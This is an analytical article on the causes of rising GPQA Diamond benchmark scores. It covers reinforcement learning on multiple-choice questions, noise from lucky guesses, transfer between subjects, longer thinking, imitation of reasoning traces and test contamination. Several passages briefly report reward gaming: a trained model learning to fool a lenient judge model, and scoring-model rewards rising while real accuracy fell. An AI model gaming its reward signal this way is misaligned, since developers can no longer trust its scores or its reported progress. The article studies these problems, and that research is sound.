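DeepSeek's training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), refines the textbook rule mainly by dividing by the spread of the rewards. One round of training on a chemistry question with four options goes as follows.

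1. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final letter.
2. A program compares each letter with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, cancels out if all 16 attempts comply.
3. The program computes an advantage for each attempt, A = (r − mean) / std, where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
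4. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to A. It limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including every word of the reasoning, whether sound or not.

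Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts solve the question properly and the other 12 guess among four options. On average 3 of the guesses will be right, so the program rewards 7 attempts. The mean reward is 7/16, or 0.44, and the standard deviation is 0.50. Each unrewarded attempt gets an advantage of about −0.88, and each rewarded attempt gets about +1.13, whether it was a real solution or a lucky guess.

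Fewer guesses succeed when a question has more options. With ten options, 12 guesses produce 1.2 correct letters on average, so luck accounts for 1.2 of 5.2 rewarded attempts. The table also includes the case where guesses never succeed, which is nearly true of questions that ask for a number. The last column sums the advantages of the 4 real solutions, which measures how strongly training favours them.

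| Question format | Rewarded attempts | Share due to luck | Total push towards the real solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 7 | 43% | 4.5 |
| Ten options | 5.2 | 23% | 5.8 |
| No options, guesses always fail | 4 | 0% | 6.9 |

The advantages of the 16 attempts add up to zero, so the 12 guesses together receive a push equal and opposite to that on the other four attempts. With four options, the 3 lucky guesses gain a total of 3.4 and the 9 unlucky ones lose a total of 7.9, so guessing becomes less likely on balance. Lucky guesses weaken the training signal by about a third compared with the format without options, but do not reverse it.

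This stops being true when the model cannot solve the question at all. If all 16 attempts are guesses among four options, about 4 succeed and each success earns an advantage of +1.73, so everything the model learns from that question is noise. Without the options, all 16 attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing, which is better. The problem is worst on hard questions, where the model has the most left to learn.

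### How serious the lucky guesses are

Whether a lucky guess counts as a marking error depends on what the developer wants to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noise in automatic marking, defines the false positive rate as the probability that the marker gives a reward when the intended reward is 0. Matching letters against a correct answer key produces no false positives if the developer intends to reward correct letters, but if the developer intends to reward valid reasoning, the false positive rate among the 12 guesses above is 25%.

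*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, describes a model that had to compare shades of colour in a picture to answer a science question. The model failed to detect the shades and described a point that was not in the picture, but it chose the right letter and received the full reward.

Blind guessing is also only part of the problem. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) splits the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right letter into two parts:

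P(right letter, given flawed reasoning) = λ/n + (1 − λ)s

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option over the distractors for bad reasons, for example because the distractors look implausible. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the probability is 0.125 + 0.30, or about 43%, with four options and 0.05 + 0.30, or 35%, with ten. Adding options shrinks only the random part, so a developer who wants a cleaner signal also needs better distractors, which cheaply produced questions are likely to lack.

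*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions. The paper reports this as a limitation, because complex medical problems in this format often have answers that are easy to guess. It concludes that the model was liable to learn to produce correct answers without mastering the clinical reasoning behind them.

By contrast, *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) cites earlier work showing that reinforcement learning with automatic rewards tends to improve the reasoning as well as the answers, as the calculation above would predict. It also tests a remedy that gives less weight to questions the model probably cannot solve. In an experiment where models learned to work out where a photograph was taken, the remedy raised the share of attempts with correct reasoning from 50.2% to 55.2%.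 The share with correct answers rose only from 55.6% to 56.0%, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed most of the improvement.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that noisy rewards are tolerable for GPQA Diamond. It scored 75.8% on the benchmark after training that included 22,000 questions graded by answer letter. But most of its other training questions were harder to guess, and they may account for much of that score.

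### Developers who left the questions out

By contrast, the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from reinforcement learning when it trained a reasoning model that matched o1 on several tests. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the team's report on the model, explains that some complex problems have simple answers that a model can guess.

It also screened the remaining question-and-answer problems by having a model guess each answer without any chain of thought. If the model guessed correctly within eight tries, the team discarded the problem. A four-option question would rarely have survived this filter, since eight random guesses include the right letter 90% of the time. With ten options, the figure is 57%.

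Kimi's developers excluded multiple-choice questions from the training set but included problems from science and technical subjects that were easy to mark and hard to guess. Where the correct answer was a phrase that could be worded in different ways, they trained a separate model to judge whether an answer matched it. Their headline comparison with o1 covers mathematics, code and questions about images, so it doesn't directly show how excluding multiple-choice questions affected GPQA scores.

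Removing the options makes answers harder to mark correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two ways of marking a small model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, including 0.028672 where the expected answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. A language model used as the marker rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one whose final box was empty.

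In that experiment, a third of all the language model's verdicts were false acceptances, more than blind guessing among four options would produce. Better graders make fewer mistakes, and DeepSeek found that language models compare short answers with a known correct one well. Still, a developer who drops the answer options has to choose between a strict program that suits numbers and formulas and a lenient judge that the model being trained may learn to fool.

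### Experiments that added science questions

Several groups have published experiments that added science questions to reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on a collection that began with 588,645 questions, about 293,000 of them multiple-choice. Language models wrote most of the multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as physics, chemistry and biology, and the researchers removed any that overlapped with GPQA. These synthetic questions had no answer key, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 answer each one several times and took its most common answer as correct.

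Akter and colleagues trained the model for 250 steps on one source at a time to see what each contributed. The scores below are on GPQA Diamond.

| Training questions | Format | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | | 31.8% |
| General-knowledge exam questions (MMLU) | Options | 32.8% |
| Synthetic questions, including science | Options | 30.8% |
| Natural Reasoning, general questions from many fields | Short answer | 33.3% |
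| NuminaMath, mathematics problems | Short answer | 33.8% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | Short answer | 21.7% |
| Synthetic mathematics problems | Short answer | 18.7% |

One GPQA Diamond question is worth half a point, so the first four sources changed the score by two to four questions, which is within sampling error. Training only on multiple-choice questions, including science questions, had no measurable effect on a model of this size. The two losses, of 10 and 13 points, are large enough to take seriously.

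The mixtures did much better. Akter and colleagues report that their method gained 11.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which would take the starting model to about 43%. Their best mixture overall contained two general questions for every mathematics problem. But mixing in other subjects beat mathematics alone by only 1.6 points, averaged over seven tests, so the non-mathematical questions seem to account for a modest part of the total improvement. The format also made little difference, as turning every question into a short-answer one improved the average by 1.2 points over a mixture of formats.

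DeepSeek's report describes a related experiment on a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions, the model scored 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The report gives no score for the model before training. A second copy, trained instead to imitate written solutions from R1, a stronger reasoner, scored 62.1%.

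Other groups have worked on the supply and marking of questions:

- *WildSci* (2026) describes a way of generating multiple-choice questions from scientific papers. The developers reward the model for the matching option and reshuffle the options on each pass so that the model cannot memorise their positions.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics students, describes a program that marks options, numbers and formulas by different rules. If the model gives the right option's content but the wrong label, it gets half credit.
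- *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used open-ended science questions and compared three ways of scoring the answers, starting each time from a model that scored 47.5% on GPQA Diamond. Scoring against lists of criteria written for each question helped. With another scoring model, the rewards rose while the GPQA score fell.

The stored answer to a generated question may also be wrong, which is a separate problem from lucky guesses. If the key names a wrong option in the earlier example of 4 solutions and 12 guesses among four options, the program rewards about 3 guesses and none of the 4 solutions, so training makes the correct reasoning less likely. A developer generating 200,000 questions can hardly afford to have specialists check each one, as GPQA's makers did. Taking a majority vote among a model's own answers catches its occasional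 mistakes but not the ones it makes consistently.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not break down the training problems as DeepSeek did. Outsiders cannot tell whether o1 practised on science questions and, if so, how many there were, whether they were multiple-choice, or how they were divided among physics, chemistry and biology. The jump in score from GPT-4o to o1 could come from practice on questions like GPQA's, or entirely from skills learned on mathematics and code.

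Newer reports sometimes give a little more detail. Microsoft AI (2026) states that, while developing its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, it used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for STEM reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. But "STEM" includes mathematics, so the label alone does not show how much of the first specialist's training covered physics, chemistry or biology.

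Even a complete list of a company's own questions would not cover everything its model learned from. Stage 3 of R1 and the imitation experiment with Qwen2.5 show that a model can gain the benefits of reinforcement learning by copying another model's written solutions. This can also happen by accident. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to train V3-Base contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have absorbed some of their abilities indirectly.

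DeepSeek is probably not the only developer of a high-scoring model to have trained on multiple-choice science questions. The questions are easy to collect and mark automatically, and companies advertise their GPQA scores. But these incentives don't prove that other developers used such questions, since the Kimi Team had similar incentives and decided against the format. For o1 or its successors, only their developers could settle the matter, by training the same model with and without the science questions.

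## How much of the rise comes from reinforcement learning

Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, developers trained larger models on more and better text, added reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, and let models write far longer chains of thought. They also trained some models to imitate the written reasoning of other models. The GPQA questions were public throughout, so some models may have trained on them. Each of these factors can raise a score, and most new models combined several. Measuring the effect of one factor requires two models that differ only in that factor, and few such pairs exist.

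### Models without reasoning training

Ordinary chat models improved greatly. Epoch AI tested dozens of them with almost the same prompt. The score for Llama 4 Maverick comes from Epoch AI's later check of developers' claims.

| Chat model (developer) | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | June 2023 version | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 48% |
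| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | September 2024 version | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 67% |

Chat models gained 34 points in under two years. By spring 2025, they had closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and the leading reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.8% in Epoch AI's tests. The general-capability hypothesis predicts a gain of this kind.

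However, reinforcement learning also influenced the chat models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from the outputs of an early version of R1, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The 23 points that chat models gained up to June 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, are a safer measure of progress without reasoning training.

Part of that gain came from larger training runs. Epoch AI plotted scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²⁴ operations, scores rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 3 models fit this trend well. Llama 3 used about ten times as much compute and scored 38%, compared with 25% for Llama 2.

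The trend probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because the bigger runs also came later and used better data and methods. Llama 3.1 405B used about 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute. The trend predicts a gain of about 3 points from that increase, but Llama scored 18 points higher than GPT-4. Even if GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the trend predicts a gain of only 8 points. Better training data and conventional post-training probably account for most of the rest.

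More training compute did not substitute for reasoning training, though. GPT-4.5, a chat model that OpenAI released in February 2025, probably took more compute to train than the reasoning models of its time, but Epoch AI found that o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 might have been expected to lead on that test because it was known for good writing.

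### The same model with and without reinforcement learning

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning is to train the same base model with and without it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 come closest to this comparison. They share a base model, and R1-Zero scored 16.7 points higher. This gap probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 had learned from an early R1. But the gap also reflects R1-Zero's practice on multiple-choice science questions and its longer chains of thought, so it measures the combined effect of several changes.

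The measured gain from reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the baseline. *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on questions from many subjects, which raised the MMLU-Pro score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9%. The chat version, which had only conventional post-training, scored 57.0%. The gain was therefore 11.2 points over the base model but only 1.9 points over the chat model. A base model has not yet learned to follow instructions or give its answer in the required form, and almost any further training teaches it to do so.

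Nobody outside OpenAI has two versions of o1 that differ only in reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would match o1's lead over GPT-4o. It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond the ratio was about 9. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, far less than the extra pretraining needed for the same gain.

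That figure depends heavily on which curve is used. On Epoch AI's broader trend of 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the 27-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 would take about 170 times the compute. The GPT-only curve must be much steeper, and it rests on very few models. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain and notes that the curve leaves out other improvements in training methods. Either way, a modest increase in pretraining could not have produced the jump. Neither calculation separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer thinking that came with it.

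### Longer thinking at test time

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer chains of thought. His evidence starts with two curves OpenAI published of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used in answering. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but each appears to span a factor of about 100. Over that span, more compute in answering raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%.

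On these figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as three times as much thinking. Ord finds a similar ratio on GPQA Diamond, where o3 needs about three times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as GPT-5 to reach the same score. This fits his rule if OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for GPT-5 as for o3, as he assumes. He accepts that reinforcement learning also improves answers of a fixed length, but thinks it contributed more by letting models make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

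Anthropic sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "extended thinking", which allows a partial test. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and expressed the gain as the increase in pretraining compute that would have the same effect. The total gain was equivalent to about 10 times the compute, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. About half of the gain was present without extended thinking, and turning it on added the rest. Because these gains multiply, each half is a factor of about 3.

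This split is less favourable to Ord than his own estimate, but it probably overstates the share due to training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the half attributed to training also came from longer thinking. Extended thinking then made the output another 10 to 20 times longer.

A more basic objection is that the two causes depend on each other. Extra compute at test time helps an ordinary model much less than a reasoning model, as GPT-4o's small gain from majority voting showed. Suppose a model scores 50% with neither change, 53% with longer thinking alone, 62% with reinforcement learning alone and 77% with both (illustrative numbers). Reinforcement learning adds 12 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, while longer thinking adds 3 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. Of the total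 gain of 27 points, 12 come from combining the two and can't be assigned to either cause alone. Ord's description of reinforcement learning as what makes long thinking productive allows for this interaction, which a headline such as "most of the gain is thinking" leaves out.

Critics of Ord's argument also reply that his exchange rate describes the methods of 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for better ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, offer some support for that reply. They trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and found that the error rate L falls with training compute C according to

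log L = −k log C + E

where E is a constant for each model and k measures how efficiently it learns. With k = 0.15, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the error rate. The accuracies Ord reads from o1's curve, 33% and 66%, imply almost exactly this value. Tan and colleagues found that k grows with model size, so the same reinforcement learning would buy more on a larger model. But the growth slowed beyond 32 billion parameters, and that part of their result favours Ord.

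Reinforcement learning often leads models to think longer, but developers can also use it to improve short answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes training on mathematics and puzzles with a fixed limit on the length of each attempt. The models became more accurate within the limit and gained less from extra length, including on GPQA Diamond. After the puzzle training, a Qwen model allowed 64,000 tokens scored 6.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond than before. A Gemma model allowed 16,000 lost 4.4 points, while a Nemotron model gained 0.7, or about one question.

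With a small token budget, a model may run out of tokens before it gives a letter. The same study used budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 56.2 points. A gain that large must come mostly from attempts that would otherwise have ended without an answer. A steep rise in accuracy as a small budget grows can therefore reflect fewer unfinished answers as much as better reasoning.

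At high effort settings, extra thinking appears to add little on this test. GPT-6 Astra does no better on its highest setting than on the next one down, but it has so few questions left to gain that this is weak evidence about harder problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) claims more generally that longer thinking does not yet reliably help on questions that depend on factual knowledge. The study varied the thinking effort of 14 reasoning models. For closed models it used the developers' own settings, including budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and it extended the reasoning of some open models by adding the word "Wait" up to 12 times.

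### Imitation of written reasoning

A model can also learn to reason at length by imitation, as R1 did in the third stage of its training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few examples that takes. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from one source, and had Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental write out its working on each. They removed faulty examples and questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 that covered 50 fields and favoured long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the working in these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips.

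| Model | Reasoning examples | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | None | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 59.6% |
| Sky-T1, another 32-billion-parameter model | 17,000 | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter copy of R1 | 800,000 | 62.1% |

In s1, budget forcing could end the model's reasoning early or extend it by removing the model's signal that it had finished and appending "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its answer. Extending the reasoning twice this way raised the GPQA Diamond score from 57.6% to 59.6%, a gain of four questions. Removing the stop signal without adding a word lowered the score to 55.1%. Forcing further thinking helped more on AIME, where the score rose from 50% to 57%.

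Most of the gain from imitation seems to come from a small number of examples. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 58.1%, and training on a chosen 1,000 gave 57.6%, both with a limit of about 30,000 thinking tokens. A random 1,000 gave 52.0%, and the 1,000 longest traces gave 59.6%. None of these differences is statistically clear. The 95% interval for the gap between the full set and the chosen set runs from −6.6 to +8.6 points. With this much uncertainty, the 7.6-point improvement over the starting model is borderline, while the 10.6-point improvement with budget forcing is more convincing.

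Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the chat model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the fine-tuning merely activated it. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer, which fits this idea. The model can hardly have learned many facts from them, so it probably learned a way of working. If so, part of what developers credit to reinforcement learning is a habit that a model can learn with little training, provided it already has the knowledge.

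The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because someone first had to train the reasoning model that wrote the traces. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that has already learned by imitation. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral reports training its Mistral Medium 3 model on about 1.3 million worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then applying reinforcement learning. The second step added more than 10 points on the 2025 AIME and 5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

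### Transfer from mathematics and code

Transfer between subjects distinguishes the hypotheses better than any of these comparisons. If a developer rewarded a model only for solving mathematics problems and its chemistry score rose, this would count against a narrow version of the checkability thesis, on which models improve only at the kinds of task they were trained on. It would support a broader version, on which training on checkable tasks drives progress in general. Weak transfer would support the narrow version over the broader one, and science scores would then depend on science training, larger models or better pretraining.

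Published experiments have mostly found weak or ambiguous transfer to science questions. In the largest, Tan and colleagues trained models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each configuration three times. Accuracy rose steadily on four unseen mathematics tests, ranging from primary-school problems to AIME. It improved only marginally on 200 SuperGPQA questions at every model size, and the larger models' scores fell on a set of logic puzzles.

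The experiment provides only limited evidence about o1. A test of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points when scores are near 50%, so a real gain of a few points could go unnoticed. Tan and colleagues also capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. If reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long reasoning productive, the cap removes much of its effect.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger gains with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained each copy of the model on 5,000 problems from a single domain and tested it on GPQA.

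| Training problems | GPQA before | GPQA after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.7% | 19.6% | 9.0 points |
| Logic (knights and knaves) | 8.1% | 21.5% | 13.4 points |
| Mixed puzzles | 10.7% | 29.2% | 18.5 points |
| Multiple-choice science and technical questions | 9.6% | 36.9% | 27.3 points |

These gains may come from more readable answers rather than transfer, because every copy started well below the 25% that blind guessing would score. A model scores that low when it often fails to give a readable letter. If it gives a readable answer 43% of the time and guesses blindly, it scores 10.7%. Raising the readable share to 78% would bring it to 19.6% without its learning any science. The mathematics and logic copies both finished below the guessing rate, so their gains may be entirely due to format. The puzzle copy finished slightly above it, within sampling error. Only the copy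 trained on science questions finished clearly above the guessing rate, and it had practised the test's own format.

Another study suggests how much such details matter. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone, using four methods. With GRPO, the method Yang and colleagues used, the model scored 28.3% on GPQA Diamond, about 9 points above the copy they trained on mathematics. The best method reached 30.9%. The gap between the two laboratories' GRPO results is as large as the transfer that Yang and colleagues measured. Given four attempts per question, the GRPO model found the right letter at least once on 47.7% of the questions, compared with 68% expected from random guessing. It evidently kept choosing the same wrong letters or often gave none.

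The order of training also had a large effect. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on GPQA after science training alone, 40.8% when mathematics training came first, and 25.4% when it came afterwards. Training on mathematics first may have helped slightly, although the 2.5-point gain is within sampling error. Training on it afterwards displaced much of what the model had learned from the science questions. Science training alone also raised the score on a mathematics test from 41.8% to 62.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics, which almost any reinforcement learning could bring out.

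Other results point the same way:

- Akter and colleagues' model barely gained from one set of mathematics problems and lost ground after training on two others.
- *General-Reasoner* reports that training on many subjects beat SimpleRL, a family of models trained on mathematics, on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9.07% to as much as 24.08% but made the models worse at programming.

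Gains from less checkable training may also transfer to checkable tests. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used a judge model to reward answers to technical questions according to a list of criteria. The trained model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 24.2% to 32.3% (48 to 64 correct answers), although none of the training material came from the test. Its scores on two mathematics tests rose by only 0.9 and 2.8 points. Since the model began at about the guessing rate on GPQA Diamond, that gain shares some of the weakness of Yang and colleagues' result.

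All of these experiments used models much smaller than DeepSeek's V3-Base. A small model may lack the chemistry knowledge that a question requires, and practice in reasoning cannot supply it. A large model that already has that knowledge could benefit more from learning to reason carefully. The s1 result hints at this, since training on mostly mathematical traces raised a 32-billion-parameter model's GPQA score. But those traces included some science problems, and Tan and colleagues saw little transfer even at 72 billion parameters.

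The gains in commercial models were broad, but their cause is unclear. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar chat models on all the benchmarks it tracks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. Scores barely changed on a creative-writing test and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains could reflect wide transfer from mathematics and code, or developers may have trained on many kinds of task. As Epoch AI notes, the selection problem applies here too, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to mark.

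### Whether the models had seen the questions

GPQA came out in 2023, so its questions and answers could have entered the training data of every later model. Epoch AI found that developers' scores closely match its own, but that match doesn't show whether the training data included the test.

The comparison makes it unlikely that developers inflated their scores substantially, for example by reporting a majority vote over many attempts as the result of a single attempt. The comparison cannot detect contamination, because Epoch AI used the same 198 public questions. A model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in both runs.

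Muennighoff and colleagues filtered their examples much as DeepSeek did, removing any that shared a run of eight words or word fragments with a test question. Such a filter misses paraphrases. It also covers only the text that the researchers added themselves, and they built s1 from a Qwen model whose pretraining they did not control.

Arithmetic puts some limits on what leaks could explain. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions and can solve a share p of the rest, it scores

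m + (1 − m)p

If o1's real ability had been no better than GPT-4o's 50.6%, it would have needed to remember 54% of the answers to score 77.3%. GPT-4o would also have had to not learn most of those leaked answers, although the same company released both models within months of each other. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, so any leaked text in its pretraining was available to both. That text could explain the gap between them only if reinforcement learning made the model better at recalling it.

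Leaked answers are harder to dismiss as an explanation for gains at the top of the scale. If a model can solve 84.5% of the questions, which was GPT-5's score, memorising a random half of the answer key would add nearly 8 points. That is most of the 12 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Faulty questions offer one possible check. If specialists found that a tenth of the keys were wrong, a score of 96% would suggest that the model had memorised answers or was good at guessing the writers' mistakes. But the makers' estimate of the share of sound questions is too wide to show whether this has happened.

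A direct test would repeat the original procedure with questions that no model had seen, then compare scores on the old and new sets. With 198 questions in each set, a fall from 96% to 84% would be about four standard errors, which is easy to detect. Researchers would still have to show that the new questions were no harder than the old ones, perhaps by giving both sets to a group of specialists.

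### Estimated size of each cause

The estimates below are in points on GPQA Diamond unless marked otherwise in the table. They overlap, so they cannot be added up to the total rise of 57 points.

| Cause | Estimated size | Confidence | What the estimate mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, data and conventional post-training | 23 points by June 2024, up to 34 by April 2025 | Fairly high for the first figure, moderate for the second | Compute, data and methods; by 2025, possibly also the outputs of reasoning models |
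| Training compute alone | At most about 12 points for each tenfold increase | Low | Larger runs also came later and used better data |
| Reinforcement learning on the same base model | At least 17 points for R1-Zero over V3 | Moderate | Longer thinking and practice on science questions; V3 had learned from an early R1 |
| o1 over GPT-4o | 27 points | High for the size, low for the cause | Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and any undisclosed changes |
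| Longer thinking | About half of the gain in equivalent compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 2 points from forced extension of s1 | Low | Depends on earlier reasoning training |
| Imitation of reasoning traces | 8 to 11 points for s1 | Moderate | Includes the benefits of the training behind the reasoning model that wrote the traces |
| Transfer from mathematics alone | Roughly 0 to 9 points in small models, and sometimes negative | Low | Learning to answer in the required format |
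| Contamination | Unknown; unlikely to explain the jump to o1, possible for part of the last 12 points | Low | Errors in the answer key |

The effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking are the hardest to separate, because developers almost always introduced the two together. The rise since spring 2025 is even harder to split by cause. Every model at the top of the list since then has been a reasoning model, and its developer has usually changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and the thinking budget at the same time.

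## What happens to the scores when the answer options are removed

Every score so far comes from questions with four answer options. Random guessing gets about a quarter of them right, and a model with a little scientific knowledge can do better by ruling options out. If newer models are also better than older ones at using the options, part of the rise from 39% to 96% comes from test-taking skill.

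### Correcting for blind guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its accuracy A is then s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the chance-corrected score:

s = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Random guessing scores 0 on this scale and a perfect paper scores 1. GPT-4o's 50.6% becomes (0.506 − 0.25)/0.75, or 34%.

| Model | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
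|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 34% |
| o1 | 77.3% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95% |

With four options, correcting for guessing widens every gap between scores by a third. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 grows from 27 points to 36, and the full rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra grows from 57 to 76. By this estimate, guessing helped the early models most, supplying about 20 of GPT-4's 39 points but only about 1 of GPT-6 Astra's 96.

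The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but models can have partial knowledge. A model that knows 34% of the answers and can rule out two distractors on all the rest scores 67% on average, but the formula estimates that it knows 56%. To measure how much the options help beyond blind guessing, researchers have to remove them or show a model only the options.

### What the options give away by themselves

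In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. When a test came with its own training questions, they trained on those. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half.

| Test | Options | Blind guessing | Model that saw only the options | Chance-corrected |
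|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | about 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The correct option lists six components and each of the nine wrong ones lists three, so the right option is the longest. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, originally had four options per question, and two researchers showed that picking the odd one out gave high scores. Its makers then cut each question to one right and one wrong option, but Chandak and colleagues' model still scored 83%.

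Adding options did not solve the problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, and language models also helped write SuperGPQA. Chandak and colleagues suspect that such distractors differ from the correct answers in ways a classifier can learn.

These figures measure the information in the options, which is more than an ordinary test-taker would extract. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not use cues in the options at all, but one that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions, as DeepSeek's R1 did, could have learned some of them.

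None of the four figures is for GPQA, and there are reasons to expect a lower one. Chandak and colleagues note that its makers took explicit measures against option-only shortcuts. The rule for choosing the Diamond questions also tended to exclude questions whose options gave the answer away to non-experts. The same experiment would also give an imprecise result on a test this small, because splitting GPQA Diamond in half leaves 99 questions for training and 99 for measurement, with a standard error of more than 4 points.

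### The same questions asked without options

Some questions make little sense without their options. In the sample question about two quantum states, any energy difference well above the spread of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts would be correct, so 10⁻³ is as good an answer as the stored 10⁻⁴. With the options, a solver whose estimate of the spread is ten times too large or too small would still choose 10⁻⁴.

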